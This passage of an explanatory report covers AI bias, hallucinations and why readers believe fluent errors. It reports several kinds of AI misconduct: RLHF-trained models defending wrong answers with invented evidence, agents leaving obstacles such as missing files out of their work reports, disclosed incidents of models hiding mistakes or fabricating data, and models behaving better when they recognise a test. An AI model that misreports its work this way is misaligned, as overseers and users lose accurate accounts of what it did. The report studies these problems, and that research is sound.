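The 61.1% figure complicates the explanation. The post-trained 8B model also did badly on direct questions, so it lacked the contrast that made the 70B result striking. The researchers studied the mechanism in the 8B model, although the concealment was clearest in the 70B model.

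The matching task also may not measure racial bias. Many revolvers are black, and English has phrases such as "black mark" in which the colour stands for something bad. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever the intention. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but the test does not show that the model would treat Black people worse. The result for names, 38.5%, is below the neutral rate, which suggests that the model might not.

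Written reasoning can conceal bias in lending decisions, as it did in hiring. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a loan test in which Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Religion appeared as a stated reason in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications, the model described the same debt burden as an insurmountable problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. The test did not compare models before and after post-training, so it does not show whether debiasing caused the preference or its omission from the reasoning.

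### When groups differ in law or fact

A model that treats every group the same will get questions wrong when the law treats groups differently. US conscription law applies to men but not women. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab, but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness tests have mostly ignored these cases. They reviewed 37 earlier test sets for language models and found that 32 equated fairness with identical treatment. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

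Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are about values, such as whether an insult harms one group more than another. The legal set covers 66 situations that one of the researchers, who has legal training, collected from American case law.

Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness checks that it does not make distinctions everywhere:

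contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.33 on both measures, and a model that always says the groups are the same scores zero on difference awareness.

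GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so scale alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues added four published debiasing prompts to the questions and tested three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, including on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. One prompt told the model that taking protected characteristics into account was illegal, so a model that ignored them was arguably following instructions. But another only asked for an unbiased answer without stereotypes. The exception was asylum, where the prompts may have made models more willing to grant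 one group's claim instead of denying both.

Such instructions can also lower scores on tests that reward equal treatment. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to review their answers for bias and correct them. Average scores across six fairness tests and two tests of general ability fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points, with most of the loss on the fairness tests. Qwen3-8B fell from 72.4 to 20.6 on one fairness test, but Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.5 to 57.8 on another.

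A model that gives the wrong answer may still be able to tell when it is appropriate to distinguish between groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models replace a hard question with an easier one. The hard question requires them to decide whether a difference between groups is relevant and what follows from it, and treating everyone the same avoids both steps. The researchers therefore have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then use that decision to answer the question.

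Across ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, the two-step prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. This supports the view that models often have this ability but don't use it. However, a model can raise its difference awareness just by making more distinctions, including wrong ones. The model could also still choose equal treatment by default in the first step. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first-step decision, the final answer did not always improve.

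A score from a single prompt is also unreliable, at least for small models, because it depends on the prompt's wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B with 22 combinations of prompt wording. The model's difference awareness score ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 on questions about harmful phrases and from 0.24 to 0.43 on the legal questions.

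### The case for equal treatment

Formal equality is the principle that a person's group should not affect how others treat them. Its main advantage is that it protects against arbitrary discrimination. If a model may treat groups differently whenever a difference seems relevant, its outputs can present prejudice as a relevant difference. Wang and colleagues accept that distinguishing between groups in the wrong situation is unfair and can make group differences seem fixed and legitimate.

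Equal treatment is also much easier to check, since a paired audit can test it directly. If a rule has exceptions, someone has to decide what they are, and models apply them unreliably. When Wang and colleagues used prompts to encourage models to make distinctions, difference awareness rose but contextual awareness fell, because the models also made distinctions where they should not have.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against race-conscious university admissions. Wang and colleagues cite the case as part of a legal trend towards ignoring group differences, but they argue that it does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that recognise them.

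The two sides disagree much more about values than about facts. Someone who thinks employers should ignore sex can still correctly say that conscription law treats men and women differently. A false answer about the law helps nobody, and no definition of equal treatment requires one.

The value questions are different, because their correct answers depend on a particular view of fairness. In one, the model must choose whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts who are Black, White or neither, and the answer marked correct is Black. Wang and colleagues defend such answers with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. A person who opposes affirmative action would answer "neither", and the same answer from a model would reflect a common political position rather than a failure to notice a difference.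 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject the values in these sets, and they advise against averaging all eight scores. The 28 wins for the two-step prompt all come from the value questions, so they show closer agreement with one view of fairness.

### Kinder than the people they imitate

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, describing a person to the model and asking how that person would answer. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares such answers with those of real people on 406 questions, most of them from three large social surveys. It reports results for 18 models, although its table lists 23.

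They order the answers to each question from least to most benevolent and give each a weight. With four options, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bias is the model's average weight minus the average among people. The percentages below are invented for a question about how important friends are.

| Answer | Weight | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all important | 0.25 | 10% | 5% |
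| Not very important | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| Rather important | 0.75 | 40% | 40% |
| Very important | 1 | 30% | 40% |

The average is 0.725 for people and about 0.788 for the model, a bias of 0.063. The real averages were close to this in the two most affected categories, at 0.066 for avoiding harm and 0.059 for giving socially approved answers. The average across all six categories was 0.027, and the category for softening negative emotions showed almost no bias. The shift is modest, but its direction was very consistent in the top two categories. Every model gave more socially approved answers than people did, and only Grok 4.1 Fast was less averse to harm than people were.

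The best evidence about the cause of the bias comes from comparing Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning increased the bias at four of five model sizes, most in the largest, and slightly reduced it at the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias enters mainly during post-training.

That conclusion is plausible, but base models may answer partly at random, as some seemed to in the hiring tests. In the example about friends, random answers would average 0.625, a bias of −0.1. A tuned model that matched people perfectly would then appear to have become kinder by 0.1, only because it no longer answered at random. This can't explain why tuned models score above the human average, but it could inflate the measured effect of tuning. The comparison also covers only one model family and does not separate the stages of post-training.

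Models showed less bias when asked to predict a person's answer than when asked to play that person, and letting them reason first also reduced the bias. Li and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions to make the people selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm. Three models still gave answers at least as benevolent as the ordinary public's on harm, social approval and helping others. A simulated survey would therefore have too few unkind respondents as well as a skewed average.

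Under the proposed correction, the model answers each question twice, once with the description of the person and once with a neutral description. The correction divides the first set of answer probabilities by the second raised to a power α, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the kinder of two answers 70% of the time with the person's description and 60% with the neutral one. At α = 0.5 the corrected share is about 66%, and at α = 1 it is 61%. In tests on Qwen3-32B, a value near 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average. At 1, several fell below it, so this correction can overshoot too.

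### Grok and the opposite political direction

Elon Musk believes that models inherit a left-wing lean from the web. In a July 2025 post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller right-wing one. His company, xAI, may have overcorrected earlier that month in trying to counter such a lean in Grok.

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI also instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to PBS. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Adolf Hitler on X. It also called itself "MechaHitler", and in one post that CBS News quotes, it treated a Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of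 hateful activism.

xAI apologised and blamed outdated code in a recent update, which it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The company said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, and Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

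Only the first of those lines is political. The other two could make a chatbot echo extremists of any kind, so xAI's account describes a mixture of political correction and excessive agreement with users. The account leaves out the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, which Czopek's report dates to just before the antisemitic posts. That timing makes the instruction a plausible cause, but xAI made other changes at about the same time.

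The historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, calling the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In an August letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", caused by an "unintended update" (Jewish Insider). If the company is right, the worst posts came from an accident rather than a deliberate correction that went too far. But xAI had intentionally published the instruction to make politically incorrect claims, so the accident can't explain everything xAI changed that week.

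## Why false answers come out fluent and plausible

Training gives a language model many more examples of common wording than of most individual facts. Suppose the training text contains a million sentences of the form "[name] was born on [date]". All of them teach the model to end such a sentence with a date, but perhaps only one gives the birth date of a particular retired schoolteacher. Even if none does, the model can still write a fluent sentence about her with an invented date.

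Training a model to imitate human text favours the invented date over an admission of ignorance, because people who write such sentences nearly always give a date. If the model has no information about the schoolteacher, it minimises its average training penalty by giving each of the 365 days the same probability. A date sampled from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each invented a different one. DeepSeek and Llama also named the wrong university. ChatGPT named the right university and missed the year by one, so its answer was the hardest of the three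 to recognise as false.

Hallucinations are fluent, specific statements that are false or unsupported. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that base models produce them for ordinary statistical reasons, and that post-training doesn't remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

### Sorting statements and generating them

The statistical argument starts from a task that is easier than writing. Someone gives a model a list of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them false ones picked at random, and the model has to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it assigns every statement a probability. The sorting rule labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

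error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and the sorting error is the share of the list that the model labels wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of false ones, so |V|/|E| is small when a question has few right answers and many wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is.

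To prove this, suppose the model labels a tenth of the false statements valid. Each of them must have a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose it labels some valid statements invalid, and that these make up a tenth of the training distribution. A well-calibrated model also puts about a tenth of its own probability on statements below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and false statements account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up half of the list.

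For the schoolteacher's birthday there is one valid date and 364 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it labels them all invalid. This mislabels every valid statement on the list, for a sorting error of one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model's guesses are wrong.

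A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The proof requires only a weak form of calibration, in which the model and the training distribution give about the same total probability to the statements above the threshold. Imitation training tends to produce this match. If the model's total were too high or too low, scaling those probabilities by one factor would lower the training penalty, so training should already have made that change. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match got worse after reinforcement learning.

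A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. One that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise declines. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that this is true only of base models.

### Facts that appear once

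A base model has to guess more often when more facts are missing from its training data. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 50 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 50/1,000, or 5%.

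Kalai and colleagues apply the same estimate to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Their singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If the rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, so these need not be the ones it gets wrong. They matter because their number indicates how many other birthdays the data probably left out.

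With N training examples, the full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it drops to 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum, because the third term alone is about 90 percentage points. The bound can't be much higher for large collections of examples, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that would err only about 20% of the time.

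The bound is cautious because it assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same things the training text covers. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates as a result. But the bound also assumes that facts have no pattern, which can make it too high for subjects where they do. For example, a model that has never come across a certain Icelandic novelist can still guess her native language. The 20% figure therefore applies to birthdays and similar facts, not to everything a model writes.

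The theory also has to define a false statement. An earlier version by Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala counted a statement as a fact if it could occur in the training documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this leaves no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all the training text is valid. Neither version covers myths that a model copies from its training text, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy such errors.

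Some mistakes come from a poor method rather than a rare fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out one letter at a time and correctly counted one D, so a better method would have helped V3 more than additional data about the word.

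Reducing errors can also reduce variety. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either generate some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For example, a model that names only California and Texas when asked for a US state never makes up a state, but it leaves out the other 48.

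### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks the information, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's average score even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and abstaining scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

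p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is greater than 0.75. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set it at 67%.)

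The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses ranks higher if only correct answers count, 64 to 60, but it can rank lower if its 36 wrong answers are penalized.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
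|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

The guesser scores four points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still rank below a mostly decent answer that contained a hallucination.

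They want developers to build penalties into the main tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the others reward guessing. A year later, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra still listed results on two of the nine tests or close versions of them. The model scored 57.2% on one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, but that score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

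The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what an ideal test-taker would do. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both grading rules and compare how often each version hallucinated, so we don't know what share of current errors grading causes. Penalties for wrong answers help only if a model has some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. Earlier research they cite found such signs in models' activations and in inconsistent answers to related questions.

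Three outcomes are also too few for many uses. This scheme penalises a birthday that is one day off as heavily as a dangerous drug dose, and a biography with one false date as heavily as one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues admit both problems, but argue that their proposal improves on tests that allow only two outcomes, right and wrong.

### What search and abstention change

The lower bound on errors assumes that a model can use only its training data. If it can search the web and finds the schoolteacher's obituary, it no longer needs to guess her birthday. Search can therefore remove many errors about rare facts. Retrieved Wikipedia passages, for example, made historical pictures more accurate. Search helps less with mistakes such as miscounted letters.

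When a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or abstain. Suppose search settles 90 of 100 questions, and guesses are right for 2 of the remaining 10. A model that always guesses gives 8 false answers, all on the subjects users will find hardest to check. If grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, that model scores 92, compared with 90 for a model that abstains on those ten.

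When a model abstains, it also withholds an answer that might have been right. A user who wants ideas for a quiz may prefer guesses, while a pharmacist may want no answer below 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include a confidence threshold. A single model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough, and testers could check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises.

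### Answers that persuade raters

Post-training on human ratings can make false answers more convincing as well as more frequent. A rater with a few minutes per answer can't check everything, so the rating partly reflects how correct the answer looks. The reward model learns this preference for answers that look correct, and the language model is then trained to produce them. Raters' preference for familiar wording, called typicality bias, has a similar effect.

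*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of the judges knew which version of a model had produced the output.

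Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the human judgements considerably.

| Task | Outputs people approved | People's error rate | Wrong outputs people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

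Each question had two options, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people who read its arguments were wrong more often than that. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple checks people tended to run but failed more thorough ones.

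Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. For the programming task, the researchers first observed that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated more strongly with human judgements (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), so training a model to satisfy such judges gave it little reward for handling difficult cases.

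The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, and readers had little time to check the answers. With more time, readers would probably catch more errors, and a developer with better raters would train a better reward model. The results show that ordinary preference training can widen the gap between looking right and being right, but they are too old and too narrow to show how wide that gap is in current products.

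*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models by rewriting answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, then comparing the models' reactions with people's. In the ratings that the reward models had learned from, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

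The reward models amplified these leanings. Across the rewritten answers, the five features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) but a clear positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). Models and the human majority preferred different answers in 39.4% of the pairs, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. Commercial chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

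Some of the polish in chatbot answers may therefore come from the reward models that stand in for raters, rather than from the raters themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure whether the preferred answers were true, so their work doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment. But jargon makes an answer sound expert, and vague claims are hard to disprove, so rewarding either makes errors harder to find. Training the reward models on extra examples where the rewritten answer was always the worse one reduced the disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

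### Error rates in late 2026

OpenAI reports an improvement on its internal hallucination benchmark, from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. This appears to be the same test behind the announcement's reported threefold drop in misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. A model might fail such a test by offering to open a file it cannot open. If so, a low score would be little evidence of how often the model invents birthdays or court cases.

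OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, which is an advantage over invented exam questions. But users flag only the errors they notice, so a model could improve a great deal on flagged cases while its most plausible errors, which nobody reported, stayed as common as before.

An error rate measured by asking each question once also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time. Suppose a model answers 97% of a test correctly on one try. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will also get 97% right on all of five tries. If each answer instead has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, it will get only about 86% (0.97⁵) right all five times.

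DeepSeek-V3 gave three contradictory birthdays for Kalai, so repeating the question was enough to reveal that it was guessing. At temperature zero, the model would have repeated one wrong date nearly every time, which would have hidden the guess. Consistent answers are a sign of knowledge only if the sampling settings allow the answers to vary.

### Work reports that omit obstacles

AI systems now carry out long tasks and report on them, so they can make a kind of error that no list of questions would catch. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning the missing file. The sum may be correct and the report well written, but the reader will think the total covers the whole year.

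According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the problem, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't do so reliably by default.

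In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that roughly equal scores on the other alignment tests are reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in actual use. If so, the measured rate of omissions could be too low.

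In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. Six selected cases can't show how common this behaviour is, but they do show that it occurs outside academic experiments.

The cause of the omissions is uncertain. Grading could contribute, as it does to guessing. If a grader looks only at the final report, one that mentions a missing file may score lower than one that looks complete. OpenAI's comparison doesn't test this explanation. The omissions also differ from the unknown birthday example, because the model had the information during the task but left it out of the report.

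### Fewer errors, harder to see

Developers and raters can correct only the errors they notice, so the errors that remain after several rounds of correction tend to be harder to notice. In an invented example, readers notice 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and correction has removed most of the newer model's obvious errors but none of its subtle ones.

| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
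|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 70 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 30 | 30 |
| All errors | 100 | 40 |
| Errors readers notice | 69 | 15 |
| Errors readers miss | 31 | 25 |

The newer model makes 60% fewer errors than the older one, but the number of errors that readers miss fell by only 19%. Readers now miss 63% of the model's errors, up from 31%.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which medical notes drafted by AI often omitted details such as how long a patient had had a symptom. A note without the duration still reads like a complete one. The article also reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Its author and editors had presumably missed them.

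Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that such systems are "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines", and that optimising them for anything other than truth will erode the truth. His description fits imitation training well, but his prediction is too sweeping. Post-training for helpfulness has also made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can recognise. In the invented example, the errors a person noticed fell by 78% in the newer model, about four times the reduction in the errors they missed, so someone who judged it by the errors they noticed would overestimate the improvement.

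## Why readers accept plausible errors

Readers who don't know whether a statement is true have to judge it by other signs, such as how easy it is to read. Decades before chatbots, psychologists showed that people find statements more believable when they are easy to read. In recent experiments with AI assistants, people adopted wrong answers, became more confident and largely stopped saying "I don't know". However, the researchers planted those errors, and it is often reasonable to accept advice from a usually reliable assistant.

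### Repetition, colour and rhyme

Psychologists call the feeling of ease processing fluency. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic experiment, which Hasher and colleagues ran in 1977. Participants heard forty statements, such as the true "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and a false one dating the People's Republic of China to 1947 instead of 1949. They rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session they heard twenty of the statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true. Other researchers have replicated the effect more than 50 times, according to *Is it all about the feeling?*

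Repetition can make a claim seem true even when people have been told it is false. In a 1992 experiment, Begg and colleagues told participants that everything one voice said was true and everything another voice said was false. Participants later judged statements from the "false" voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard.

Presentation can also make a statement easier to process. Reber and Schwarz tested the effect of this in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), in which 229 students judged 32 statements about which country a city was in. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the easily read statements true more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. A later analysis of 70 studies found an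 effect of 0.49 for repetition.

Rhyme also makes statements seem more accurate. People judged "Birds of a feather flock together" a more accurate description of human behaviour than a version ending in "flock conjointly". *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other things that make a message easier to process, including readable handwriting, clear audio and a familiar accent.

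*Illusory implications* describes a rival to the fluency explanation for the effect of repetition. In this theory, people believe any idea they entertain and have to make an effort to unbelieve it. The theory explains the colour results less well, since the students entertained every statement, whatever its colour.

Chatbot answers are usually clear and well organised, so the same tendency should make them more believable. But the classic experiments used single sentences, so they don't show how much clarity and organisation add to belief in a page-long answer. A false answer may also feel familiar because it resembles true statements the reader has seen. People who study a list containing "bed", "dream" and "snooze" often say later that "sleep" was on it when it wasn't. Reber and Unkelbach thought such resemblance might make new statements seem truer, but said in 2010 that little research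 had tested this.

### Why ease is usually a good sign

Reber and Unkelbach argue that fluency is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements a person meets are true. For example, if someone judging 100 true and 100 false statements has already met 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, and those feel easy, then 40 of the 50 statements that feel easy are true.

| | True | False | Share true |
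|---|---|---|---|
| Feels easy | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Feels harder | 60 | 90 | 40% |

If readers call every easy statement true and every harder one false, they get 130 of 200 right without knowing any of the facts. That is 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Now suppose a language model rewrites all 200 statements in smooth prose, so that every one feels easy. Half of the easy statements are now false, so the same rule is right only 50% of the time. The rule fails because people are poor at telling whether a statement feels easy because they have seen it before or because it is well worded.

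Good wording used to be some evidence of the writer's knowledge. A person who writes a clear, detailed paragraph about kidney disease has probably spent time on the subject. A language model can write that paragraph just as easily when the details are wrong, because its training rewards typical wording.

People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach first showed participants statements whose truth they knew, using colour to make some easier to read. For some participants, all the easy statements were false and all the harder ones true. When these participants later judged unfamiliar statements, they called the harder ones true more often. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found such a reversal harder to produce when the training used repetition instead of colour. Participants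 in these experiments could see which training statements were false, but chatbot users often never find out which outputs are, so they have less chance to learn this distrust.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning. Their three experiments included 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a problem.

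The problems came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants could consult a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, next to each problem. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification in both cases. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half the problems. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

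The table shows the share of problems people solved in the first and third experiments. It includes problems on which they had access to the chatbot but didn't use it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 14 points lower when it was wrong (15 in their summary). Because the researchers chose at random when the chatbot would be wrong, this is strong evidence that the advice caused the difference.

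People with the chatbot also reported more confidence in their answers (77.0%) than people without it (65.3%). Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the advice they received was wrong. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, roughly five points higher than without AI. But both groups were overconfident, by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it.

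In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy whether the advice was right or wrong, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. Frequent users who received right answers under time pressure still solved 71% of the problems, more than people who had more time but no AI.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped.

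The improvement is smaller than those rejection rates suggest, because payment and feedback also made people much better at solving problems without AI. When given wrong advice, they scored 19 points below that higher baseline, while people in ordinary conditions scored 12 points below theirs. The baselines are rough, since they rest on one problem per person, but they give no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

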